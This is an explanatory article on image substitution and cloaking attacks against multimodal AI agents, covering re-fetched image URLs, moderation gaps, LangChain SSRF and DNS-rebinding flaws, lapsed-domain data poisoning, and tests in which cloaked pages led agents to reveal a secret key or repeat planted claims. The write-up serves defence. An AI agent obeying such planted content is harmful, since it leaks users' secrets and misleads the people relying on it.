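# Remote image substitution attacks on multimodal AI agents

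## What image substitution is

An image substitution attack makes an AI agent read a different image from the one a person or program approved. It works because agent software often handles an image as a web address and fetches that address more than once, without checking that every fetch returns the same image. Operating-system researchers described the underlying fault in the 1970s, and security engineers call it "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU). A program checks something and later relies on the result, but the thing has changed in between.

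### Agents, images and addresses

A multimodal agent is an AI model that takes in images as well as text and acts through tools, a browser or a computer. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents that operate a phone work. The user types a task on a computer. The agent software requests a screenshot from the phone, draws numbered boxes around the buttons and fields, and sends it to the model with the task and a record of earlier actions. The model answers with a structured instruction such as "tap element 3". The software converts this into touch coordinates, the phone carries out the tap, and the process repeats with a new screenshot. The content of a picture therefore directly affects the next action, and the model can treat words inside a picture as instructions.

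Besides screenshots, an agent also encounters product photos, charts in reports and scans attached to messages. These images can be passed to the model by value, as the image data itself, or by reference, as an address that whichever program needs the picture uses to fetch it. Web pages usually pass images by reference. In the sample page of MDN's *Populating the page*, a guide for web developers, the page's text identifies the picture only by file name, and the browser requests the picture separately when it reaches that name. Passing images by reference keeps messages short and lets one stored copy serve many readers. It also means that approving a message that contains an image address does not approve the picture itself.

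Fetching an image from a web address takes several steps, and the result depends on all of them. The software looks up the domain name on a name server and gets back a machine's numeric address, which it will probably store for next time. It connects to that machine and, if the web address begins with https, sets up encryption and verifies the server. Then it sends its request. The reply may contain the image, or it may be a redirect to another web address, in which case the steps start again with that address. A cache, which stores earlier replies on the client or somewhere along the route, may reply in place of the origin, the server that handles requests for the address. Encryption protects a reply in transit, but the next fetch may still return a different one.

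The web's designers meant addresses to behave like this. *Representational State Transfer (REST)*, a chapter on the design principles of the modern web, defines a resource (the thing that an address names) as "a temporally varying membership function", meaning that the set of values it corresponds to can change over time. In one of the chapter's examples, "the authors' preferred version" of an academic paper and "the paper published in the proceedings of conference X" may be the same document today, but only the second phrase refers to a fixed text. Similarly, an address for today's weather map should return a new picture tomorrow. Nothing in an ordinary image address shows whether its content is meant to stay the same or change.

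### The file that changes between two calls

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, give the standard example of TOCTOU. A Unix program runs as root, the administrator account, and saves data to a file that an ordinary user has named. The program should write to the file only if that user has permission to write to it. It first makes an `access` call to the operating system, which checks whether the user may write to the file at a given path, such as /tmp/X. If so, the program makes an `open` call, which opens /tmp/X for writing. Because the program runs as root, `open` would succeed on any file, so the earlier `access` check is the only protection.

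Between the two calls, the user replaces /tmp/X with a link of the same name to /etc/passwd, the system's password file. The `access` call has already checked the harmless file, but the `open` call opens the password file, and the user can now write to it. Both calls work correctly on whatever /tmp/X refers to at that moment. The mistake is in the program, which is written as if the name must refer to the same file both times. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw.

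Bishop and Dilger distinguish a programming condition from an environmental condition, a distinction that also applies well to images. The programming condition holds when a program leaves an interval between two operations and the second depends on the result of the first. The environmental condition holds when an attacker can invalidate that result during the interval. A flaw is exploitable only if both hold. If the file is in a directory that no untrusted user can alter, the programming condition still holds, but an attacker cannot exploit it.

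They also work out how far trust in a path has to reach. Let w(I, o) be true if some untrusted user can change what the name o refers to during the interval I. For a path that runs through directories d₁ to dₙ to a file f,

w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f)

where ∨ means "or". One alterable directory anywhere along the path is enough. A web address has a similar chain behind it, made of the domain name, any redirects, the origin and any caches, and control of a single link in it can be enough to change the picture that arrives. An attacker may not even have to redirect anything. When a program reads a file, Bishop and Dilger point out, altering the file's contents does the job just as well as making the name lead elsewhere. Agents read images, so both routes are open.

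Unix has a remedy for redirecting attacks. When a program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a handle that refers directly to the file rather than to its path. Another process cannot point that handle at a different file, so a program that checks and then uses the same descriptor gets the same file both times. If the program looked up the path again after the check, it could get a different file. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a pathname "is not a stable reference to a specific file object".

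An image address is, if anything, less stable than a Unix file name. An attacker on a Unix machine has to manipulate links to change which file a name refers to, whereas the owner of a web address can legitimately change what it returns at any time. The closest equivalent to a file descriptor is the image data itself. It is more stable than a descriptor because another user may still edit an open file but cannot edit a copy that the program holds in its own memory.

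Researchers have recently extended the study of TOCTOU to AI agents. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) covers agents that call a series of tools, Jiang and colleagues cover agents that use a browser, and *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) covers agents that operate a desktop. The objects they study are files, messages, live pages and screens. A remote image, which software fetches from an address when it needs the picture, is simpler than any live page, so the fault can be defined exactly.

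### The definition

Let F(u, t, c) be what address u returns at time t to client c. A check approves the image on the basis of

F(u, t₁, c₁)

and the model reads

F(u, t₂, c₂).

The fault exists when nothing forces these two to be equal.

The fault, which is the programming condition, is in the software and exists even if the address has returned the same picture on every fetch so far. In an image substitution attack, somebody exploits this fault by making the model read a different image from the one that passed the check. To do this, the attacker must meet the environmental condition, which is having some influence over F. If a company's agent fetches pictures twice, but only from a server that the company runs and secures, the agent has the fault but may be at little risk from it.

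A check here may be a moderation model that looks for forbidden content, a detector of hidden instructions, a person who glances at a preview, or the agent's own earlier look at the image. It may also be a filter that approves addresses without inspecting the image. Such a filter examines where the address leads at t₁, and the definition covers it if F stands for the destination as well as the content.

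An earlier version of this function, in the REST chapter, depends on time alone. On a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, someone suggested identifying a reply by its resource and the exact time of its creation. David Booth, of HP Software, answered that this leaves out a parameter, since the reply may depend on anything in the request, and proposed a function from time and request to representation. The c in F covers slightly more than Booth's request, because a server can also respond to things the request does not state. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) sorts the signals a server can use into four classes: the name and headers the client declares, its network address, the technical fingerprint of its connection and page rendering, and its behaviour over time.

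The definition therefore covers a change of client as well as a change of time, and in agent software the client often changes. A moderation service may fetch the picture from one company's machines and the model's provider from another's, while the user views it in a browser at home. Shortening the window between the check and the use cannot prevent substitution between clients, because F(u, t, c₁) and F(u, t, c₂) can be different pictures even when t₁ = t₂ = t.

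Repeating the check does not settle the matter either, because each fetch reveals only one value of F, for one moment and one client. Fielding (2007), who devised the abstract model REST, remarked on a consortium mailing list that those who access a resource cannot observe what its owner thinks it is; they see only the replies. Even after a checker has fetched an image ten times, whoever controls the address can still send a different image to the next client.

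### Four cases

An attack is not substitution if the image is malicious from the start and the checker misses it. Zhang and colleagues describe an example on phones, in which a malicious app lays text over the display at about 3 percent opacity. The text is too faint for a person to notice, but the models read it reliably. A user who looks at that screen and sees nothing wrong has looked at the same pixels that the model receives, so the two values of F (or their equivalent on a phone) are equal. The check fails because the user cannot see text that the model can read. A defence that guarantees the model receives exactly the approved image would deliver this malicious image intact, so only a better checker helps.

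In the plain case of substitution, the image is harmless when it is checked and somebody replaces it afterwards, so F changes between t₁ and t₂. For example, a moderation model fetches a chart from an address and approves it. A few seconds later, the agent fetches the same address and receives a picture with instructions written across it. Even a perfect checker would have approved the chart, but the check doesn't protect the agent because nothing ensures that it receives the image that was approved.

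A similar attack involves no web address. Some of the phone agents that Zhang and colleagues studied save each screenshot to storage that other apps on the phone can also write to, then copy it to the computer. A malicious app with permission to use that storage can tamper with the screenshot before the agent's software collects it. The image is not remote, but two parties can reach the same path, as in the Unix case. The term "by value" therefore describes a single hand-over, not a whole system. If software receives the image data, saves it under a name, and later reads it back by that name, it is passing a reference again.

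In the third case, a person and an agent open the same address at the same moment, and the origin returns one picture to the person's browser and another to the agent. This is substitution if the person's viewing was the check, and the difference between c₁ and c₂ alone accounts for the different pictures. *A Whole New World* (2025) recounts that fraudulent sites have long used this practice, called cloaking, to show a harmless version to search engines and security scanners and the malicious one to the people they target. Chen and colleagues stress that agents make this harder to detect, because the user receives only the agent's answer and has no occasion to notice that the agent saw something else.

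Chen and colleagues fetched pages from the 10,000 most popular sites with two clients that differed only in the name they declared. One used an ordinary browser's name and the other used ChatGPT-User, the name of OpenAI's fetching software. The client using the agent name got the same page on 74 percent of sites, an altered page on 5 percent and a refusal on 21 percent. Most of the alterations were not specific to AI names, since an unknown bot with an invented name also received altered pages on about 3 percent of sites. One major news publisher, however, served AI clients a page with a bank's sponsored copy while browsers received the publisher's normal page. The detector does not register a changed image if the surrounding text stays the same, so the study shows that sites vary their replies by client, but not how often they vary the images.

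Finally, suppose the company that hosts an image re-encodes it between the check and the use to save space. The file's bytes change, but the picture looks the same. By the definition, the fault is present and the two values of F differ, but nobody has attacked anything. The same thing can happen between clients at a single moment, because web servers may choose a file format to suit the program making the request, which REST treats as a normal part of how the web works. Such innocent variation is common enough to make naive comparisons unreliable. When Chen and colleagues compared pages without allowing for it, they flagged 7.2 percent of sites by chance alone, about as many as they flagged using the AI names. They reduced the false alarms to about 1 percent by fetching each page several times as an ordinary browser and counting only differences larger than the page's own variation. That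 works for a survey, but it is harder for software to decide about one picture. If the software requires identical bytes, it will reject the re-encoded image, and if it tolerates small differences, it has to know which ones are safe.

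## Where agent software downloads the same image more than once

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices, and a supplier's message contains the web address of a scanned invoice. When a clerk opens the message, the clerk's browser downloads the scan to show a preview. The company's software sends the address to a moderation model or a detector of hidden instructions, which downloads the scan to inspect it. Another part of the software downloads the scan to measure its size, which affects the price of the request to the agent's model. The software then sends the address to the model's provider, whose servers download the scan for the model to read. If the clerk has to answer a question from the model, the software may send the whole conversation to the provider again with the answer, which can cause another download. Finally, the agent may give the address to a second agent that enters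 the payment, and that agent also downloads the scan.

In total, five clients make six downloads from one address, though not every system makes all six. The table pairs each check with the use that relies on it, and its last row covers address filters.

| The check | The use | If the address returns something else in between |
|---|---|---|
| A person looks at a preview | The provider downloads the image for the model | The person has approved a picture that the model never reads |
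| A moderation model or injection detector scans its own download | The provider downloads the image for the model | The verdict applies to a different picture |
| A token counter measures its own download | The provider downloads the image for the model | The cost estimate is wrong |
| The model reads the image on one turn | The provider downloads it again on a later turn | The model's earlier answers describe a picture that is no longer in the conversation |
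| One agent reads the image | A tool or a second agent downloads it | The two work from different pictures |
| A filter looks up where the address leads | The software connects to the address | The request goes to a machine that the filter would have refused |

The same download can be a use in one pair and a check in another. When the provider first downloads the invoice, the model uses the picture that the clerk previewed. That reading becomes a check if the agent relies on it to decide that the invoice is genuine and then passes the address on. Coding agents have the same problem with scripts. Lavi (2026) reported in *Bypassing Cursor Agents Guardrails through a Script Inspection Design Flaw* that an agent inspected one copy of an installation script and then ran a separately downloaded copy.

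### Downloading an image to measure it

Models process text and images as tokens, and providers bill for input by the token. For its GPT-6 Astra model at the "high" detail setting, OpenAI covers an image with squares of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies the number of squares by 1.2. An image of 1024 by 1024 pixels needs 1,024 squares and counts as 1,229 tokens. OpenAI scales down an image of 2048 by 2048 pixels, which then counts as 3,000 tokens. A web address doesn't contain the image's dimensions, so a program usually has to download the image to calculate its token count in advance.

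The token counter in AgentScope, a framework for building agents, downloads each image to read its width and height, trying up to three times if the server returns an error. It does so even when the developer has asked for low detail, although for several models the token count at that setting is fixed. The counter processes the whole list of messages and keeps no copies of the images, so an agent that counts its tokens before every turn downloads every image in its history each time.

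OpenAI also offers a token-counting service. OpenAI's *Counting tokens* explains that a developer sends the service the same payload as the real request, including image URLs, and gets back the exact number of tokens. The service presumably needs the image to give an exact count, so counting tokens before sending the real request probably causes two downloads. OpenAI does not document whether the two steps share a copy.

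Checking an image's token count protects only a budget. If the origin later returns a larger image, the company pays more than it expected or the request exceeds a limit. The download itself can still do damage if it goes to the wrong machine, as happened in LangChain.

### What the model providers document

According to Anthropic's *Vision* and the corresponding guides from OpenAI, Google and Meta, a developer can send an image as a web address, as inline data or as an uploaded file. Inline data is the image itself, encoded as text (for example, in base64) and placed inside the request. For an uploaded file, the developer sends the image to the provider once and then refers to it by an ID or address the provider issues.

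Google's Gemini API fetches the content at a web address while processing the request, and Google's comparison of input methods lists external addresses as "fetched per request". An agent that puts the same address into ten requests should expect ten downloads. Anthropic and OpenAI do not say explicitly who downloads the image, but in their examples the developer's machine sends only the address and some text, so the provider has to download it. *Conversations API bug*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, provides direct evidence of this for OpenAI, whose servers replied "Error while downloading" to developers who submitted image addresses.

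Some services leave the download to the customer. For example, Claude models on Amazon Bedrock and on the Google-managed version of Google Cloud accept images only as inline data. The customer's software therefore has to obtain the image, and it can check the same bytes that it sends to the model. But if it gives the moderation service the image's address and downloads the image separately for the model, the two may receive different images.

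Google also runs a "content moderation check on the URL" and returns an "unsafe" status if the address fails. Google does not document whether this check inspects the address alone or the file behind it, or, if it inspects the file, whether the model receives the same copy. If Google downloads the file once and uses that copy for both purposes, an attacker cannot swap the image between this check and the model's reading.

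OpenAI offers two ways to moderate an image. The first is a separate request to its moderation endpoint, which accepts an address or base64 data, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*. A developer who sends the address to the endpoint and then to the model gives an attacker a chance to change the image between the two downloads. Sending the same base64 data to both avoids this. The second way is to ask for moderation scores within the request to the model. This removes one request, though OpenAI does not document whether the moderation model and the main model receive the same download. The main model also generates its answer whatever the scores are, so the developer's software has to check them before it releases the answer or takes any action that depends on it.

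Neither way defends well against instructions in a picture. OpenAI's moderation model checks images for self-harm, sexual content and violence, but its "illicit" categories cover only text. An invoice with "send the payment to this other account" written across it fits none of the image categories. Catching such an image requires a different detector, which will probably download the image separately.

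### Later turns and stored copies

An agent usually takes many turns to finish a task. Anthropic explains that every request in conversations and agent work resends the full history. If the history includes an image as a URL, the software sends that URL again on every turn. Anthropic does not document whether it downloads the image each time or reuses an earlier copy, so a forty-turn task might cause one download or forty.

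OpenAI lets developers resend the history, cite the ID of the previous response or keep the conversation in a stored object. It saves responses for 30 days by default, but items in a stored conversation have no such limit. OpenAI does not document whether it stores the picture itself or just its address. In the forum thread, developers got the download errors when they added a message to a stored conversation, before they had asked a model to read it. So OpenAI's servers fetched the image at that point and may have saved a copy. One participant later asked a follow-up question about a picture without resending it and got a sensible answer, which either a saved copy or a second download could explain.

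A developer can test for repeated downloads by hosting an image, running a conversation of several turns and counting the requests for the image in the server's log. The result holds only until the provider changes its service, which it can do without updating its documentation.

Addresses that expire help a little. The example in Google's *Increased file size limits and expanded inputs support in Gemini API* uses a signed address, which contains a code granting access to a stored file for one hour. New downloads fail after that, but during the hour anyone who can write to the storage can replace the file, because the code grants access to whatever the storage holds under that name.

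Inline data is the simplest way to keep an image the same across turns, provided that the company's software keeps its copy, but the software has to resend every image in full on every turn. Uploaded files avoid this. The server that originally hosted the image has no control over a copy in the provider's storage, and none of the operations that Anthropic lists for uploaded files (upload, download, list, retrieve and delete) overwrites the file behind an existing ID. A file ID is still a reference, however. One developer in the OpenAI thread uploaded a file, used its ID, and received an error about a failed download from Microsoft's Azure cloud, so OpenAI apparently turned the ID into an address in its own storage. The risk of image substitution is much lower here than with an outsider's address, because an attacker would have to tamper with the provider's storage or the customer's account.

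Google's options need more care. Google deletes directly uploaded files after 48 hours, so an agent whose task runs longer has to upload the image again. If the agent downloads it again from the original web address, it may get a different image. Developers can also register files that they already keep in Google Cloud Storage. Registration gives Google access for up to 30 days, but Google also lists these files as "fetched per request", so anyone who can write to the storage can change the image after the developer has checked and registered it.

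### Passing images to tools and other agents

When an agent passes an image to a tool, the tool often downloads the image itself. In *Responses.create rewrites image URLs*, a developer on OpenAI's forum described a bot that was meant to send users' photos to a separate analysis tool. The tool kept receiving a broken OpenAI address whose access code had expired in December 2023. The developer believed that OpenAI had rewritten the original address. Another forum member answered that the model never sees an image's address, because the API uses it only to download the picture. If that is right, the model probably made up the broken address.

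The developer solved the problem by also writing the address into the text of the user's message, where the model could copy it into its instruction to the tool. The tool now received the right address, but OpenAI and the tool downloaded the photo separately. The risk was small because the address led to the developer's own storage. If a stranger supplied the address, the server hosting the photo could send one picture to the model and another to the tool.

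The Model Context Protocol (2025), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, lets a tool return either an image result, which contains the picture as base64 data, or a resource link, which contains an address. Software that receives an image result can scan the picture and give the same data to the model. However, the tool may have just downloaded the picture from a web address, and any check made before then applies to an earlier download.

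A resource link has fields for the address, name, title, description, file type, size, icons and general notes. It has no dedicated field for a hash or version number that would tie the link to particular content, although a developer could put one in the general notes. A detector that scans the tool's reply checks the picture's description but not the picture itself, which a program fetches later. The protocol's specification does not guarantee that links in a tool's reply will appear in the server's list of resources, so the software cannot rely on that list to confirm what a link refers to.

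The specification allows icons, the small pictures that an application shows beside a tool or resource, to be supplied as either a web address or inline data. It advises applications to check that the address belongs to the same domain as the client or server, or to a trusted domain. Because this checks only the icon's source, the owner of a trusted domain can still change the icon afterwards.

The July 2026 revision of the protocol may increase the number of references in use. It removes sessions, and a server that needs to remember something between two calls now issues a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). If the handle is for an image, only the server determines which picture it refers to on the next call.

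### The LangChain case

The token counter in LangChain, a framework for building agents, shows how an address filter can itself have a TOCTOU fault. To count the tokens in a conversation, a function in the `langchain-openai` package accepted any image address in the messages and downloaded the image to learn its dimensions, unless the developer had asked for low detail.

This was server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider makes a server send a request it should not send. Anyone who could choose the image address could make a server inside a company's network contact machines that outsiders usually cannot reach. On cloud platforms these include a metadata service, which may give credentials to programs running there. Corgea's *LangChain affected by SSRF*, a copy of the security advisory, adds that token counting may happen outside the call to the model, for example in code for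 logging or budgeting, where developers are less likely to expect a download. The fault is listed as CVE-2026-26013 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. MITRE's record under the same title (2026) gives a publication date of 10 February 2026 and a severity of 3.7 out of 10.

LangChain's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.1.9. Before each download, the package checks the address and refuses it if it leads to a private network or cloud metadata service, or is of an unsuitable type. The new version also limits downloads to 50 megabytes and five seconds, and adds an option to turn off image fetching.

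However, the new check and the download looked up the domain name separately, which made DNS rebinding possible. An attacker who owns the domain controls which IP address its name server returns for each lookup. They can answer the first with the address of a public machine, which the filter approves, and the second with the address of a machine inside the company's network, where the download then goes. Requiring HTTPS makes this harder because an internal machine normally has no certificate for the attacker's domain, but even a failed connection can reveal that a machine is there.

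This second fault, CVE-2026-41488, was in the protection that LangChain's developers had added in response to the first. NVD's *CVE-2026-41488 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, dates it to 24 April 2026, about ten weeks after the first became public. The developers fixed it in version 1.1.14. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-76* (2026) lists all earlier versions as affected, which is a little misleading because only versions 1.1.9 to 1.1.13 had a check that rebinding could defeat. Before 1.1.9, an attacker could supply an internal address directly.

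GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026) gives the second fault a severity of only 3.1 because the function never returned the downloaded data to the caller, logged it or exposed it in any other way. It passed the data straight to an image library that read the width and height. An attacker could not use the fault to read an internal document, but could still probe blindly, inferring from delays or error messages whether an internal machine accepts connections. MITRE's record of the fault includes a 27 April assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no exploitation. The same mistake would matter more in software that passes the image on to a model, since the model could describe an internal picture to the attacker. vLLM, a program for running models on one's own machines, also downloads images for them and has had download faults.

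The LangChain fault involved swapping the destination of a request, not the picture. In DNS rebinding of this kind, the attacker wants the request to reach a machine that the filter would have refused, and the contents of the image hardly matter. To swap the picture, an attacker can have the same public server return a different image the second time. An address filter will correctly approve both downloads, because both come from a permitted machine. A detector that inspects every picture does not stop a server from contacting an internal machine, because it can inspect a picture only after the request has gone out.

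Version 1.1.14 therefore closes the gap between the address check and the counter's download, but does not affect which picture the model receives. Turning off image fetching in the package prevents the counter's download. The address still goes to the model's provider, whose own download may return a picture that no earlier check covered.

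## Who can change what an image address returns

The supplier in the invoice example can replace the scan at any time, because the supplier runs the server that holds it. Other people may also be able to replace it without the supplier knowing. They differ in how many images they can change, whether they can choose who receives the new one, and how long the change lasts.

HTTPS stops few of the attackers who can change what an image address returns. It lets a client check that the reply came unaltered from a machine with a valid certificate for the domain, but most of these attackers either control such a machine or can put a file on one.

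| Who | What they can change | For whom | For how long | Does HTTPS stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner of the origin | Every image on the server | Any client they choose | As long as they run the server | No |
| The buyer of a lapsed domain | Every address under the domain | Any client they choose | As long as they pay for the domain | No, because they can get a certificate |
| A user of a shared host | The files they can write to | Usually everyone | Until someone restores the file | No |
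| Someone who controls a redirect | Where the address leads | Clients that follow the redirect | Until its operator corrects it | No, because the new destination has its own certificate |
| Someone who controls a name record | Which machine answers for the domain | Clients that look up the name | Until the owner restores the record and stored lookups expire | Only if they cannot get a certificate |
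| Someone who can alter a cache | The stored copies | Clients that the cache serves | Until the copy expires or the operator deletes it | Not if the cache itself handles the encryption |
| Someone on the network between client and server | Replies passing through | Clients whose traffic they carry | While they stay in that position | Yes |

### Owners, users and intermediaries

The origin's owner is the most likely attacker when a stranger sends an agent a link. Domains and servers are cheap to rent, so the stranger can set up their own origin instead of breaking into someone else's.

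Someone who overwrites a picture on a shared host, such as a company's cloud storage, normally changes it for every reader at once, because the host's software controls who receives which file. This is easier to notice than a change shown only to some readers, because the person who approved the original will see the new picture if they open the address again.

Control of a redirected address can pass to someone else by accident. GitHub forwards visitors from an account's old name to its new one, but another user may be able to register the old name and recreate the project there. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) counts 304 such accounts among those behind tool servers for AI agents. An image address that relies on a renamed account has the same weakness.

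Someone who can edit a domain's DNS records has nearly as much control over what its addresses return as the domain's owner. They can usually get a valid certificate too, because certificate issuers test whether an applicant controls the domain. HTTPS does stop an attacker who can only send false DNS answers to one victim, because that attacker has no valid certificate for the domain.

An attacker can also exploit a name record without editing it. *8 Million Requests Later*, by the security company watchTowr, describes web addresses whose name records still point to cloud storage that the owners have deleted. Anyone who registers storage under the abandoned name can publish at the original address.

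Caches matter most when they belong to a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers store and forward copies of other people's sites. The CDN holds a certificate for each site and encrypts the reply itself, so a false copy in its cache reaches the client with a valid certificate. Chen and colleagues found that two CDNs, Cloudflare and Akamai, served 49 percent of the sites they measured. In the same study, an intermediary, apparently acting on behalf of a news publisher, produced the page of sponsored text that the publisher served to AI clients. Companies between the origin and the reader can therefore already choose different content for different clients.

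### Lapsed domains

The holder of a domain name pays for it for a fixed period, and if they stop paying, anyone else can eventually register it. The new holder then controls what every old address under that name returns, including image addresses that other people copied into documents years ago.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much this mattered for AI training data. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Each user of the dataset downloads the pictures again, and may get a different picture from the one the list's compiler saw at the same address. The researchers called an attack that exploits this difference "split-view poisoning". It is image substitution in which months or years can pass between the listing and the download.

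In 2022, researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets on two occasions, from two data centres each time, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups reported that it did not exist. Expired domains had hosted 0.71 percent of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51 percent of those in COYO-700M. The share was higher in older datasets. It was 6.48 percent in PubFig, a set of celebrity photos from 2010, and between 0.09 and 0.24 percent in three datasets published in 2023.

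The researchers ranked the expired domains that were for sale by the number of images each dollar would buy. At 2023 prices, about $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 41,000 and 75,000 images respectively. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could already have bought the domains behind 0.1 percent of its images for less than $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses and some domains had lapsed by then.

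To find out whether anyone still downloaded these images, the researchers bought six domains for each dataset and logged requests for twelve months from August 2022. They also obtained certificates from Let's Encrypt, a free issuer, so they could log HTTPS requests too. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from search engines and other unrelated programs. The researchers counted a dataset download only if a single network address requested at least 90 percent of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of the address's requests. Even with these criteria, they found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they returned an error message each time.

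The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had carried out the attack, and found none. In Conceptual Captions 3M, whose original pictures they had, they searched for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. One domain matched, but its new owner was a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand domains with altered images and found nothing malicious. This is reasonable evidence that no crude, large-scale attack had taken place. But the search would have missed an original owner who swapped the pictures, or a server that sent poisoned images only to people other than the researchers.

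The attack works the same way against agents, but the percentages do not carry over, because LAION-400M is a sample of old web addresses and an agent often follows a link that somebody sent that morning. *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) explains that most generic domains, such as those ending in .com, typically pass through a renewal period of 30 to 45 days, a recovery period of 30 days and a final wait of five days before anyone else can register them. A domain is therefore very unlikely to change hands between a check and a use a few seconds apart. Agents are more exposed when they rely on an old approval, such as a product catalogue that someone reviewed last year or a list of trusted domains that nobody has updated.

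An attacker needs far fewer images to affect an agent than to poison a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues simulated poisoning by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, which made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. An agent may act on a single image, so an attacker needs to control only one address that the agent will read.

Later measurements suggest that lapsed addresses remain a problem, though none repeats the 2022 survey. Over 32 days in July and August 2025, Muzammil and colleagues found 1.5 million domains that someone had re-registered after they expired. Business customers of Infoblox, a company that handles domain lookups, were still looking up 66,000 of them, and the researchers classified over 9,000 as malicious. Gambling sites were the most common kind. The classifier judged whole websites, so the study does not show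 how many of the new owners replaced images.

Other recent papers give figures for broken links. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that by June 2024 only half of the documents in OBELICS, a dataset of web pages with pictures, still had all their images. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), a crawler tried about 372 million image addresses from another dataset, DataComp, and downloaded 76.1 percent. Most broken links are probably no use to an attacker, because the file is gone but the domain still has its owner. They still show how quickly lists of image addresses go out of date.

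Abandoned cloud storage can be even easier to take over than a domain. Starting in November 2024, watchTowr found about 150 deleted storage areas on Amazon's S3 service that software or documents still referred to, and registered them again under the same names. It received more than 8 million requests in two months, some from government networks and banks, at a cost of a little over $400, including logging. Most of the requests that watchTowr describes were for software and configuration files, but the same takeover would work for images. The addresses were ordinary HTTPS links on Amazon's own domain, so neither a certificate check nor a filter that allows Amazon's domain would have detected the new owner.

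### Serving different clients different images

Some website owners have protected their work from AI companies through selective serving, in which the origin sends different content to different clients. Kudurru, a tool the startup Spawning launched in October 2023, tracks the network addresses of programs that collect images for AI training. It either blocks these programs or sends them unwanted content, such as a picture of a raised middle finger (Michigan Public, 2023). According to HOLO's *Mat Dryhurst Resurfaces Prescient Data Defence Network* (2025), early tests shut down img2dataset, a popular program for downloading image datasets.

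Img2dataset seems to have been an easy target because a server could have recognized most of its downloads from one line of text. A single user-agent string, the text in which a client names its software, accounted for 77 percent of the traffic that Carlini and colleagues logged at their domains. The string was built into img2dataset and identified the client as a February 2020 version of Firefox, which few people would still have been using. The figure describes one program in 2022 and 2023, and its users could have changed the string, but automated clients can be this uniform when everybody keeps the default settings.

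In early 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six AI web agents, several older automation tools and human visitors to test sites for *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026). By combining evidence from the network, the connection and the browser, they could tell all six agents from people and from one another. Settings meant to disguise an agent often made it more conspicuous. The researchers left out general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which typically fetch pages with simple requests, because these were "trivial to detect or block". A model provider's image downloader is probably just as easy to recognise, since it doesn't need to run a full browser.

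An agent that drives a real browser on the user's own computer is harder to identify. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, some of these agents had the same connection fingerprints as people using the same version of Chrome, so the researchers also needed evidence from the browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that browser fingerprints distinguished seven agents poorly when several shared the same fingerprint. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished them much better. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection recognised only one of the seven.

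An attacker who controls only an image has less evidence about the client than one who controls the page around it. A request for a single image involves no typing or scrolling, and the server cannot run a script inside an ordinary photo to examine the browser. This hardly matters when the client is a provider's downloader, because its name or network address may be enough to identify it.

### The cloaking tests on agents

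Two tests in 2025 examined how agents respond to content that a server prepares only for them. For the paper *A Whole New World*, Shaked Zychlinski of JFrog, a software company, built an internal website with a page of programming documentation. People saw the ordinary documentation, but when the server detected an agent, it returned a page that asked the agent to prove its identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer and explained how to find the key. Zychlinski tried this with Cursor, a coding agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn, and reported that the attack succeeded every time.

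The result shows that a cloaked page could make a then-popular coding agent follow a harmful request. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that a malicious site can "reliably distinguish an AI agent from a human user". Zychlinski tested one agent product on one page and did not report the number of runs or how often the server misclassified a person as an agent. The test also had no comparison in which every visitor received the malicious page, so it can't show whether cloaking made the attack more successful or only kept it hidden.

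*OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), by the AI security company SPLX, describes two demonstrations aimed at OpenAI's Atlas browser, ChatGPT and Perplexity. The first used a website for an invented designer. The site showed people a normal portfolio but served AI clients a page that called the designer a "Notorious Product Saboteur", and Atlas and other tools repeated the accusation. SPLX took this as a sign that the tools do not verify their sources. But because the designer did not exist, the tools had little else to compare the page with. A real person with a long public record might be harder to defame.

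The second demonstration had a better comparison. SPLX wrote five résumés for an invented job and configured the server to give AI clients an inflated version of one of them. Atlas scored that candidate 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people saw, she scored 26 and came last, while the other four candidates' scores did not change. The altered résumé almost certainly caused the difference. But SPLX published only one ranking for each version, which is weak evidence for its claim that cloaking "reliably" changes what AI search tools read.

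Neither Zychlinski nor SPLX changed an image. A server can vary an image as easily as a page, but these tests do not measure how agents respond to a substituted image. They also provide little evidence of how often such attacks happen. Chen and colleagues surveyed 4,705 popular sites in October 2026 and found only four that addressed AI systems in text that browsers did not receive. Two served documentation for coding agents, one served an introduction for AI readers, and the fourth belonged to the publisher with the sponsored page. Malicious cloaking was therefore rare or absent on the popular sites they could measure, but an attacker could still target one company by sending it a link to a little-known site.

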